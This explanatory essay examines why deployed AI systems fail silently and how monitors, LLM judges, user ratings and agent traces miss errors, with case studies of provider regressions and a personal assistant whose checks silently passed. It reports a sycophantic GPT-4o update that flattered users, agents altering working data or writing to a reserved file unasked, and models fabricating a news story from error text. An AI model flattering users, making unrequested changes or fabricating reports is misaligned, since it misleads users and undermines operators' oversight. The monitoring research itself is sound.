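Processors can share defects as well. A manufacturing defect usually affects a single chip, so another chip will probably give the correct answer. But as Vavelidou and colleagues explain, a design flaw affects most or all chips made from that design. Comparing the outputs of two such chips may not reveal the error, and an answer key computed on a third may contain it too.

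Some tests check a calculation without a known correct answer by reversing it, for example by encrypting a message and then decrypting it. If a chip makes matching mistakes in both directions, it will recover the original message and pass the test, but no working machine will be able to decrypt what it encrypted. Decrypting the message on a chip with a different design would reveal the mistake.

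## Wrong answers from AI systems that raise no error

When a program sends a question to a language model over the internet, the server returns a status code with the answer. A code of 200 means that the server ran the model and returned some text, but the text may be wrong. The model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one of the more likely ones, whether the answer turns out right or wrong. No step compares the text with the facts, so a false statement raises no exception and the server still returns 200.

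The software around a model can also fail without raising an error. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) studied gateways, which are programs that pass requests to models from several providers. They call a failure loud if it produces a signal that standard monitoring detects, such as an error code or a crash, and silent if the gateway returns a 200 (the HTTP code for success) and passes every health check but the content is wrong.

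One of Pandey and Singh's silent failures happened in their own test system, which kept conversation histories in a shared store. When the system switched to a backup provider, nearly all conversations kept their context with five running at once, but only about 28% did with 100. The conversations had overwritten each other's histories, so the backup model received fragments of the wrong ones. Every request returned an HTTP 200 success status, and Pandey and Singh noticed the failure only because they were already testing whether the model remembered earlier facts.

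Their catalog has five entries, three loud and two silent, which is too few to support their conclusion that the most severe failures are silent. It has no entries for mistakes by the model itself because they found no report of one specific enough to reproduce. They take this as a sign that such mistakes are hard to document. That is plausible, but they looked mainly in the bug trackers of three gateways, and few people who get a wrong answer from a model would think to report it there.

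To detect a model's mistakes, a monitor needs a source of correct answers to compare against. Operators don't have one for most questions, which is largely why they use the model. They rely instead on substitutes, such as users' reactions, later events, changes in the inputs, or grades from another model.

### How often users object

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users react when an AI system fails them. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations with identifying details removed. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 100,000 of the English conversations and labeled 62,557 of them as containing a failure.

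| Label | What it means | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | The user did not react to the failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | The user complained, corrected the answer or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to one failure and missed another | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for overt signs of trouble would catch 12% of failures. But such a monitor could flag 21% of the failed conversations, because mixed conversations also contain an overt reaction. An engineer who read a mixed conversation would find the failure the user had complained about but might miss the other one.

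The 79% also depends on how people used the chatbot. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. Since there are 13,189 visible and mixed failures in all, longer conversations contain at most about 13,200 invisible ones. At least 36,200 invisible failures, or 73% of all invisible failures, must therefore come from single-message conversations.

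Operators have to monitor single messages, so the 79% figure may still describe their traffic well. It is weaker evidence that users fail to notice mistakes, because if someone saw at once that an answer was wrong and went to a search engine, the exchange would still count as an invisible failure.

In the most common type of invisible failure, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user leaves without reaching their goal or complaining. One sign the labeling model had to look for was that the user sent no further message. Satisfied users also stop writing, so the label's accuracy depends on whether the model correctly judged that the last answer fell short.

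Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that users in this field are often experts who can verify the answer and are willing to argue. A programmer can test an answer by running the code, while someone asking about history or medicine usually has no comparable check. Complaints are therefore a better guide to failures in some subjects than in others, and a subject may have few complaints simply because users can't check the answers.

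Both authors are affiliated with Bigspin AI, a company in this field, and they recommend their categories for monitoring AI products. They have published their data and code, so others can check the labels.

### Newer models without users

The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To see whether the results held for newer models, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the messages from 2,000 conversations that each had a single user message. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

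However, no user ever saw the new answers. Each conversation ends with the model's answer, but a failure counts as visible only if the user reacts. Almost any failure in this test would therefore count as invisible, however obvious it was, except perhaps where the user's only message already complained about something. Potts and Sudhof chose not to simulate user replies because they could not assume the replies would be realistic. That was sensible, but it means the test provides no evidence on whether people notice newer models' mistakes.

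The test is more informative about the failure rate, but Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus could reliably detect failures in the old conversations because it was far more capable than the models that produced them. It had no such advantage over the newer models, and it may have missed mistakes that it would make itself, so the true failure rate could be above 10%.

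The original answers' failure rate of 41.7% in the sample of 2,000 is also hard to reconcile with the main study. If at least 36,200 of that study's roughly 63,000 single-message conversations failed, their failure rate was at least 57%. Chance can't explain a gap this large, so the sample or the labeling probably differed in some other way.

### How often LLM judges are wrong

Claude Opus 4.6 acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another AI system's output. Measuring a judge's error rate requires cases with known answers, and Potts and Sudhof had none for their final labels. They read transcripts by hand to develop the categories, then compared the labels that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave to 10,000 conversations.

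Disagreement between two judges sets a minimum on their errors, although they can both be wrong when they agree. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of cases on which they disagree. The average of the two rates is therefore at least half that share.

| Question for the judges | Agreement from transcripts | Minimum average error | Agreement from summaries |
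|---|---|---|---|
| Was the conversation free of failures? | 78% | 11% | 93% |
| Was there a failure that the user did not react to? | 75% | 12.5% | 91% |
| Did the model state something false with confidence, unchallenged? | 80% | 10% | 97% |
| Did the model answer a different question from the one intended? | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| Was it a walkaway? | 49% | 25.5% | 91% |

For walkaways, the judges agreed about as often as two coins would.

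Because agreement between judges was so low when they worked from transcripts, Potts and Sudhof switched to a two-stage method. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". The judge then chose its labels from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation. This method raised agreement considerably, and they used it for the full study. But two judges who read the same report can be misled by the same mistakes. If the tagging models missed a false claim, both judges would probably label the conversation a success.

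The tags were uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed in 85% of cases on whether a conversation contained a factual error, so on average they were wrong at least 7.5% of the time. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance for the tag "over-delivered", which means that the answer included more than the user wanted. Potts and Sudhof found this tag on 17% of the original answers and 28% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and suggest that newer models may be wordier. The increase is hard to interpret because there was so little agreement on when the tag applies.

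Potts and Sudhof also write that the judges disagreed on only 6% of cases. That figure averages over the four possible labels (no failure, visible, invisible and mixed). If one judge chooses "visible" and the other "mixed", the conversation counts as half an agreement, because both judges rejected the other two labels. The judges gave different labels to 12% of conversations, and to about 28% when they worked from transcripts.

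Errors of this size matter most when failures are uncommon. If 5% of conversations fail and a judge misclassifies 11% of both the failed and the successful ones, 70% of its flags will be false. Operators can correct the failure count only if they have measured the judge's errors on the same system and the same question. GPT-5.4 had a specificity of 97% on items from scientific reviews, but that task was much narrower than deciding whether a conversation met someone's needs.

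### What user ratings measure

Many chatbots let users judge an answer directly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. How well these work depends on how many people click them, and providers publish little about that. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on user feedback, but their accounts of the regressions described below do not give the share of answers that users rate.

Practitioners doubt that the users who respond to surveys are typical. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected comments for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. One workshop participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. According to one of the reviewed papers, users may also find reporting too much trouble or may not know they can do it.

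To illustrate the effect of low response rates, suppose a service gives a million answers a day, of which 5% are wrong. Users click thumbs-down on 0.2% of the wrong answers and on 0.05% of the right ones, perhaps because they dislike the tone of a right answer.

| | Normal day | After a bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Thumbs-down on wrong answers | 100 | 120 |
| Thumbs-down on right answers | 475 | 470 |
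| Total thumbs-down | 575 | 590 |

The daily total has a standard deviation of about 24, so a rise of 15 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The operators would have to add up 23 days of ratings before the change reached three standard deviations. Reading the rated answers would be of limited help, because on a normal day more than four-fifths of the thumbs-down are on right answers.

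Ratings can also improve while accuracy falls. If the same update made answers more pleasant, so that users clicked thumbs-down on only 0.045% of right answers, the daily total of thumbs-down clicks would fall to 543 even though the service gave 10,000 more wrong answers a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes can favor agreeable answers. It also believes the update's changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

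Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The results looked good, as did most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, though none of those evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. The comparison also relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on it. Participants in the NIST workshops called this general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it.

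Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released the update on April 24 and 25. After two days of watching usage and feedback, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. By then the update had reached a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

User feedback therefore counted in favor of the update before release and helped reveal the problem afterward. This may be because an average rating can rise even if a minority of users object strongly. Written complaints also explain what is wrong, unlike a thumbs-down.

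### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers are tested later, such as when code fails to run or a shop refuses an item that a customer sends back. These outcomes are a stricter test than users' reactions, but they take time and often never come. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes correct labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

The time between a wrong answer and its first visible consequence adds to the detection delay. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells customers that they have 30 days to return an item when they have 14. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone tries to return an item after the 14th day and the shop refuses. A monitor that relies on refused returns can't detect the problem in the first two weeks, however many customers have received the wrong answer.

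Monitoring can record the outcomes of one kind of mistake and miss those of another. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells some customers that they can still return an item when the deadline has passed, and tells others that the deadline has passed when it has not. The shop will refuse the first group's returns, but the second group will keep their items. A list of refused returns would contain only the first mistake, even if the second were more common.

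Operators can use outcomes only if they connect each one to the answer that led to it. This requires extra logging and long observation periods, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers practitioners face. Many uses of a chatbot, such as getting advice on a personal decision, may never produce an outcome that anyone could record.

### When only the right answer changes

Operators have all of their system's inputs immediately, so they commonly monitor those for changes. A drift detector compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm if their distribution has shifted. It doesn't need the right answers, but it can detect only some of the changes that make a system less accurate.

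Let x be a question and y its correct answer. The probability of seeing the two together is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A set of questions without their correct answers contains information only about P(x), the distribution of questions. If the correct answers change but the questions don't, P(x) stays the same. The total variation distance between the old and new inputs is then zero, so no detector can flag the change more often than it raises false alarms. Adding the model's answers to the data doesn't help, because an unchanged model gives the same answers to the same questions.

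The shop's assistant illustrates both kinds of change. Normally 80% of the questions it receives are about returns and 20% are about delivery. Customers might start asking more about delivery, or the shop might shorten its return period from 30 days to 14 without updating the assistant, which would make all of its answers about returns wrong.

| | Normal | More delivery questions | New return period |
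|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions about returns | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on returns | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Accuracy on delivery | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 96.4% | 94% | 18% |
| Accuracy estimated from the inputs | 96.4% | 94% | 96.4% |

The estimate in the last row multiplies the current share of each type of question by the assistant's past accuracy on that type. It is exactly right when the mix of questions changes, but it misses the collapse in accuracy caused by the new return period.

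The estimate depends on an assumption, known as covariate shift, that the right answer to any given question stays the same and only the mix of questions changes. Other methods make different assumptions:

- Under label shift, the right answers become more or less common, but the inputs that belong to each one look the same as before. If spam doubles but individual spam messages don't change, operators can estimate the new share of spam from the share that their filter flags, provided they know the filter's error rates.
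- Under calibration, the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The operators can then use the average confidence as an estimate of accuracy.

The new return period breaks all three assumptions. The assistant would go on answering "30 days" with the same confidence as before.

Drift detectors also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Under the old policy, if questions about returns rose to 95% of the total, the inputs would change considerably, but the assistant's accuracy would improve to 97.6%. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to tell "when a model becomes stale" and how large a deviation should lead to a review. Neither question can be answered from the size of the input change alone.

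Operators can avoid the problem by observing something else. Without any statistics, the shop could flag the assistant for review whenever someone edits the returns policy. It could also compare a few randomly chosen answers with the current policy. With accuracy at 18%, five answers would almost certainly reveal the mistake, but detecting a fall from 96% to 94% would take a much bigger sample.

### Regressions that providers missed

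Large AI companies use most of these methods but have still released changes that made their products worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of seven such regressions.

| Regression | Began | Fixed or reversed | What the provider's own checks showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | From April 28 | Good evaluations and user ratings |
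| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | Evaluations did not capture it |
| Anthropic: corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Evaluations did not capture it |
| Anthropic: faulty choice of tokens | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | Evaluations did not capture it |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Slightly lower performance, much shorter waits |
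| Anthropic: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Anthropic: instruction to be brief | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | No decline at first, then 3% in a broader evaluation |

These dates give the time to a fix, which is longer than the time to detection. OpenAI knew by April 27 that something was wrong. In 2025, Anthropic began to investigate because complaints kept increasing. That was in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. In 2026, it was looking into complaints by early March, but at first could not reproduce the problems.

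The three bugs of 2025 differed in how easy they were to recognize from the output. The bug that corrupted output sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, which a short program can detect. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The bug that sent requests to the wrong servers only made the answers worse, and nothing in any single answer identified the cause.

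In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for choosing tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug, in which a fast method for finding the most probable tokens occasionally returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, first listed Claude Opus 3 as affected on September 12, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

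The first regression of 2026 began when Anthropic deliberately reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had correctly shown a small loss of quality, but the company misjudged whether users would accept it. A monitor that compared the product with its specification would have found nothing wrong.

The lost reasoning is a better example of a silent failure. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Two unrelated changes hid the bug from Anthropic's staff in most of their own sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week.

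The bug's deletions also stopped requests from reusing stored data from earlier ones, which Anthropic believes is why some users separately complained of reaching their usage limits too soon. A chart of how often resumed sessions reused stored data might have revealed the bug without anyone judging the quality of an answer.

Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is not enough to compare the two models, but the result suggests that a newer automated reviewer can catch some failures that an earlier one missed.

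Anthropic says users' reports helped it isolate the problems in both years. The list above therefore has the same survival bias as the bug reports. An update that made answers on an obscure subject less accurate but no less pleasant to read might never appear on it.

### Changes in style that anyone can count

A regression is much easier to measure if it changes the wording of the answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a faulty training signal had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is about 78 times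 as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

OpenAI could track the habit week by week in real traffic, and compare personalities to find the one responsible, because counting a word requires no oracle. It could not have done this for a habit of getting dates wrong, since a wrong date can't be told from a right one without an oracle.

Even here, someone first had to notice the mentions of goblins and decide to count them. When OpenAI searched a later model's training data, it also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It concluded that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which a word count alone could not have shown.

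### Who has the evidence

The information needed to recognize a wrong answer is often split between organizations. In the shop example, the company that provides the model may have the conversations, while the shop has the return policy and the list of refused returns. Neither can find the wrong answers alone. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and Rao and colleagues cite work suggesting that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing the records.

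Privacy rules can prevent a company's own engineers from seeing evidence of failures. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. During the 2025 incident, this kept them from examining many of the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. The restriction also makes it harder to audit a random sample of ordinary conversations, where most unreported failures would be.

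The NIST report collects practitioners' comments and published work, so it can identify obstacles but not measure how many failures they hide. Participants reported several obstacles more basic than a lack of good statistics: they often did not know what to measure, had no agreed standards for monitoring, and had not always recorded how well a system performed at deployment. Without that baseline, operators who learn that 6% of today's answers are wrong can't tell whether the system has become worse.

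## What the records of AI agents reveal about their failures

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a database or an email account. The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. A record of these steps gives a monitor more information than a single question and answer. If the operators kept the relevant parts, the record may show where a task went wrong even when the final answer looks fine.

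### What an agent's trace holds

A complete trace of an agent's work would include its instructions, the user's messages, every tool call with its result, any reasoning the model wrote, and the final answer. A trace recorded with default settings may contain much less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, sets out what software should record about each call to a model.

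| Information | When to record it |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and provider | Always |
| Number of tokens read and written, and why the model stopped | Recommended |
| Type of error | If the call ended in an error |
| Messages to and from the model, and its instructions | Only if the operators choose to |

The convention warns that messages are likely to contain personal information. *gen ai events*, an earlier version of the convention, also mentions their size and the risk of slowing down the application. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the messages optional for whole agent runs as well.

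In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model calls a weather tool. With the default fields, the example record of the tool call contains the tool's name, its type and an identifier, but neither the city nor the weather. If the model had requested the weather in Rome by mistake, only the identifier would be different. The default fields can still reveal an agent that calls the same tool fifty times or uses far more tokens than usual, but a monitor needs the messages to catch a wrong city.

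Even with the messages, a step can look correct but be wrong because of an earlier one. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that confused a client with a near-duplicate. Later steps fetched the wrong client's profile and correctly applied the risk rules to it. Each step passed its own checks, and the operators took several days to detect the problem from odd patterns in the final decisions.

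Averages can hide such a weak step. In one of Pandey's simulations, the first of five steps had a confidence of 31% and the other four averaged 87.5%, so the average for the chain was 76%. If those figures were accurate and the steps independent, the chance that all five were right would be 18%. A monitor that flagged the lowest confidence in the chain would find the weak step, but only if the model's confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

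### Effects that the trace does not show

The result a tool reports may differ from what the tool did. An agent can also make changes that nobody asked for. According to the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), up to 27% of failures on the DSEval benchmark came from silent changes to the agent's working data, such as altering the original table, even when the final output was correct. A check of only the final output would miss these failures when the output was correct, and the next task to use the altered table would start from wrong data.

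*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes several failures of this kind in a personal assistant that runs on a single Mac. The assistant collects information, keeps notes, and sends summaries and answers through messaging apps. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and uses models from eight providers. Wu, an independent researcher, had protected it with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior.

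In one incident, an agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the surrounding software reserved for its own use. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model replied with a short code if nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code before delivery. The user received no replies for 13 hours. A trace of the model's work would have shown a successful file write followed by a normal series of replies.

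Wu's follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes a longer-lasting failure in the same assistant. For about five months, two jobs sent text to a note-writing program with options it did not support. The program discarded the text, wrote a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and reported success. The 327 notes it created this way ended up in the assistant's search index and regular summaries. Wu found them only because an unrelated question led to a count of zero where there should have been entries. A check that read back each note could have detected the problem on the first day.

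The records can also overstate failures. The assistant's delivery software reported a total failure whenever any one messaging channel failed. During an eight-hour outage of one channel, every job recorded that its delivery had failed, although the other channel had delivered everything.

### How an error page became a news analysis

One of the assistant's nightly jobs looks for connections across about 290 notes. It first has a model summarize the notes in batches, then has a model combine the results. Wu traced how this job produced a false news story:

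1. A malformed character in text from the web cut off a request to the model partway through.
2. The server rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging code printed that message to the same output stream as its results, so the calling program stored the error as if it were a summary.
4. A model received the stored errors and an instruction to find connections. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about a company that hosts AI models.
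5. The assistant sent this to the user as a routine report.

There was no such crisis. Wu calls this behavior "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a believable false output. In a gray failure, the system's own detector misses the problem. Here the user also received false evidence that the job had worked.

Even under OpenTelemetry's default settings, the trace of this job would have contained a sign of the failure, because the rejected request's record would have included an error type. But the final request succeeded, so its record would have shown no error. The error messages were only in its prompt, and the default settings leave out prompts. An operator who stored prompts could have searched them for phrases such as "HTTP Error" without needing an oracle or judging whether the analysis was true.

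The main repair was also simple. Wu changed the logging code to print its messages to a separate stream, which kept them out of the results. Instructions to the model not to invent facts were a further safeguard, but the model had only done what it normally does, which is to write a fluent continuation of its input.

Two other incidents had a similar cause. In one, an automated alert ended up in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on their computer. In the other, a model received a list of research papers as background and announced a software release that had never happened. Wu's fourth example of fabrication came from an ordinary script. When its call to a model failed, the script sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that a model had written it. An operator relying on that record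 would have concluded that the call had succeeded.

### Who noticed the silent incidents

Wu's June study covers 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026. It includes only incidents that reached the running system, went through a period when every automated indicator looked healthy, and had a completed investigation.

| Why the failure was silent | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 | An alarm in a monitoring script did not work on the Mac's older command shell |
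| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software discarded an error or its cause | 5 | An alert reported "Bad Gateway" when the real cause was an exhausted quota |
| A model or script turned bad input into plausible text | 4 | The false platform crisis |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool could not do its job | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

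Wu reports that the incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the study also describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. Many of the longest delays in detection came from mismatches between parts that worked correctly on their own but were not tested together.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the incidents (roughly 15 of the 22), by noticing, for example, that a summary was shallow, that one message had arrived as two, or that a report had not arrived. Unit tests discovered almost none, largely because the study covered only silent failures, and a failure caught by a test is not silent. The 70% therefore suggests that reading output catches failures that tests miss, but it doesn't show that reading is better than testing. In Yan and colleagues' data on Microsoft's generative AI services, people reported 38% of incidents,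 but that figure also includes failures with an obvious error.

Wu then asked whether the assistant's own checks, as they stood before each incident, could have caught it. They would have fully caught none of the first 15 incidents, though they might have given a partial warning in two. Twelve of the 15 involved something that no check had ever covered. The lack of full detections is also partly a result of selection, since the study included only incidents in which the checks had stayed green. New checks that Wu added afterward would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

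These figures come from one system with one operator, who may be unusually attentive, as Wu acknowledges. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the assistant, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted both papers under Wu's supervision. Wu and Claude also classified the incidents, with no independent reviewer. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check the counts, but the reports would not include an incident that nobody noticed.

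### Monitors that fail silently

Sixty-seven of the assistant's checks could not have detected anything. The program that ran them looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but their code was in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran empty code for each one and recorded a pass. Counting how often each check ran would have revealed the idle checkers in the T2C trials, but it would not have revealed this problem, because all 67 checks ran on schedule.

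Wu found them by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to protect. The check still passed. Wu now requires this kind of fault injection, which tests the monitor itself, for every new check.

A pass is evidence of health only if a failure would have made a pass less likely. Suppose a working check detects a share d of failures, and a share k of checks are dead and always pass. The chance that a randomly chosen check passes despite a failure is

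P(pass | failure) = k + (1 − k)(1 − d)

The 67 empty checks are about 8% of the 827 the assistant had by the end of the study. If 8% of checks are empty and the rest detect 95% of failures, a check will miss 12.6% of failures on average, instead of 5%. Finding the empty checks would help more than improving the working ones from 95% to 99%, which would lower the miss rate only to 8.9%.

Tools for investigating failures can have the same flaw. In the 60-day incident, the assistant could not write backups to an external drive. The operators ruled out six explanations over several weeks. The cause was a macOS privacy setting that blocked scheduled programs from accessing the drive. The setting also blocked the operators' diagnostic programs, which returned empty results that the operators took to mean nothing was wrong. The tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

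In August and September 2026, a person read the code of the assistant's monitors and asked what each would report if the thing it checked had already failed. Wu writes in the October study that several would have reported success.

| Monitor | What it reported | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Check for tampering with a log | "OK" | It gave the same result if someone had deleted the whole log |
| Scan for leaked passwords and keys | "No leaks" | It gave the same result if the scanner could not run |
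| Report on service quality | Two measures passed | Nobody had ever measured them |
| Weekly check of the main model | Healthy for three months | It was testing the last backup model |
| Alert for a complete loss of the models | No alert | It searched for a message that the program never wrote |

The last of these had passed its test because the test itself supplied the missing message. A test that gives a monitor an artificial sign of failure shows only that the monitor recognizes that sign. Operators can find out whether a real failure would produce the sign only by causing the failure in the system, or in a realistic copy of it, and waiting for the alert.

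Even a perfect score on such tests can be misleading. Wu tested the assistant with 16 sabotage scenarios, ten of which repeated known incidents. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added new checks in response to earlier misses.

### What an automated reader can catch

Since a person reading the output had found most of the silent incidents, Wu built a program to take over some of that work. It checks the assistant's output every day with five rules, each based on a past incident. One rule looks for error messages in text meant for the user, and another for repeated filler. If a rule flags the output, a language model reviews it. The model must support each problem it reports with an exact quote from the text, or the program discards the report.

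Wu labeled 24 incidents, including the original 22, to find out how many a program that reads only message content could detect. Such a program could fully detect three and partly detect five. The other 16 left nothing wrong in the text of any message. For example, a job that never runs produces no text. The program could therefore detect, fully or partly, at most about one-third of these incidents, whatever rules it used.

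This is consistent with the earlier finding that a person reading the output had noticed about 15 of the first 22 incidents, because a person also notices when an expected message doesn't arrive. Even if those 15 included all eight incidents at least partly within the program's reach, a person would have found about seven that the program could not. Detecting some of these should be easy to automate by comparing the list of scheduled jobs with the list of delivered messages.

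Wu tested the rules on 14 outputs.

| Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of fabrication | 6 of 6 |
| New kinds of fabrication | 0 of 4 |
| Legitimate output | 0 of 4 |

The first result shows that the rules work as intended, but it does not estimate how well they would catch other failures, because Wu designed them from those incidents. The second result is expected, because the rules look for particular phrases and patterns, and a false claim that a conference had accepted a paper can be worded exactly like a true one. But four cases are too few to give a precise rate. A program that caught 53% of new fabrications would still miss all four about 5% of the time.

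The test did not include the language model. Wu suggests that the model might recognize new kinds of fabrication, but the program normally uses it only on outputs that a rule has flagged. A better model would therefore not help the program detect new kinds that match no rule. Sending the model a random sample of unflagged outputs as well would at least test whether it can find them.

On its first day of live use, the program raised a false alarm over star ratings that legitimately appeared many times. Wu corrected the rule, and the program flagged nothing during the next 26 days, which were a trial period. Wu had planned another 14 days to measure its performance and got usable data for 12 of them, again without a flag. Following analysis rules set before looking at the data, Wu reported precision as undefined, because there were no alarms from which to calculate it. By October 5, 2026, the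 program had completed another 56 daily runs without a flag. By the rule of three, the 94 runs without a flag suggest false alarms on at most about 3% of days.

The quiet period did include fabrications. On August 18, a person noticed that a nightly summary contained an invented label for the reliability of its sources and too high a rating for a social media post. None of the five rules could detect this, so Wu added a sixth. A person also noticed that nearly all of a summary's citations came from a single month. The first repair passed 22 tests but only moved the problem to another part of the archive, because the tests checked how the program selected notes, not which months appeared in the summary. The person noticed the problem again, and the second repair worked.

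The program that watched the assistant had ten silent failures of its own by early August. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a healthy document and reported that the document had been cut off. In another, it reported that its findings affected the assistant's quality scores, but it added the findings too late to change them. The program caught none of the ten during ordinary operation. People found them by checking its reports or code, and the first draft of Wu's paper missed two.

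### Two of seven failure modes

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites Pandey's claim that no standard metric detects more than two of seven kinds of failure in AI agents. The seven include a chain of errors that starts with a confused client record, tools that return old or incomplete data without reporting an error, and recommendations that become repetitive.

Pandey judges that none of the five methods would reliably detect any of the seven failures, but did not measure this by running the methods on sets of failures. According to a table in the paper, accuracy would detect two of the failures and two benchmarks would detect one each, but only partially or after a delay. The two methods that compare text with a reference answer would detect none.

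The paper's experiments cover four of the seven failures and use simulated data. In one experiment, recommendations narrow from 20 categories to three over five weeks while accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88. Bajaj presents this as an empirical case of a metric missing a failure, but Pandey had set those accuracy figures in advance. The simulation shows that accuracy could stay flat while variety falls, but not how often this happens.

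The same experiment contains a warning about the measures that Pandey proposes instead. One is normalized entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories:

H = −(1 / log K) × sum over categories of p × log p

Here p is the share of outputs in a category and K is the number of categories. Pandey expects H to fall before accuracy does, giving early warning. In the simulation, H instead rose from 0.965 in the first week, with 20 categories, to 0.973 in the fourth, with eight. If K were fixed at the original 20, eight categories could score at most 0.69, so K must have been reduced as categories disappeared. An operator who adjusted K this way would miss the loss of categories as long as the remaining ones were equally common. Counting the categories, which Pandey also proposes, does reveal the loss.

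The choice of methods also makes the result less surprising. The two benchmarks test AI systems on fixed tasks, usually before release, so they could hardly detect a tool that starts returning old data in one company's system months later. An operator would probably also have complaints, staff corrections and other business records. Pandey's examples from real systems were often discovered through such records, though the paper gives few figures for them.

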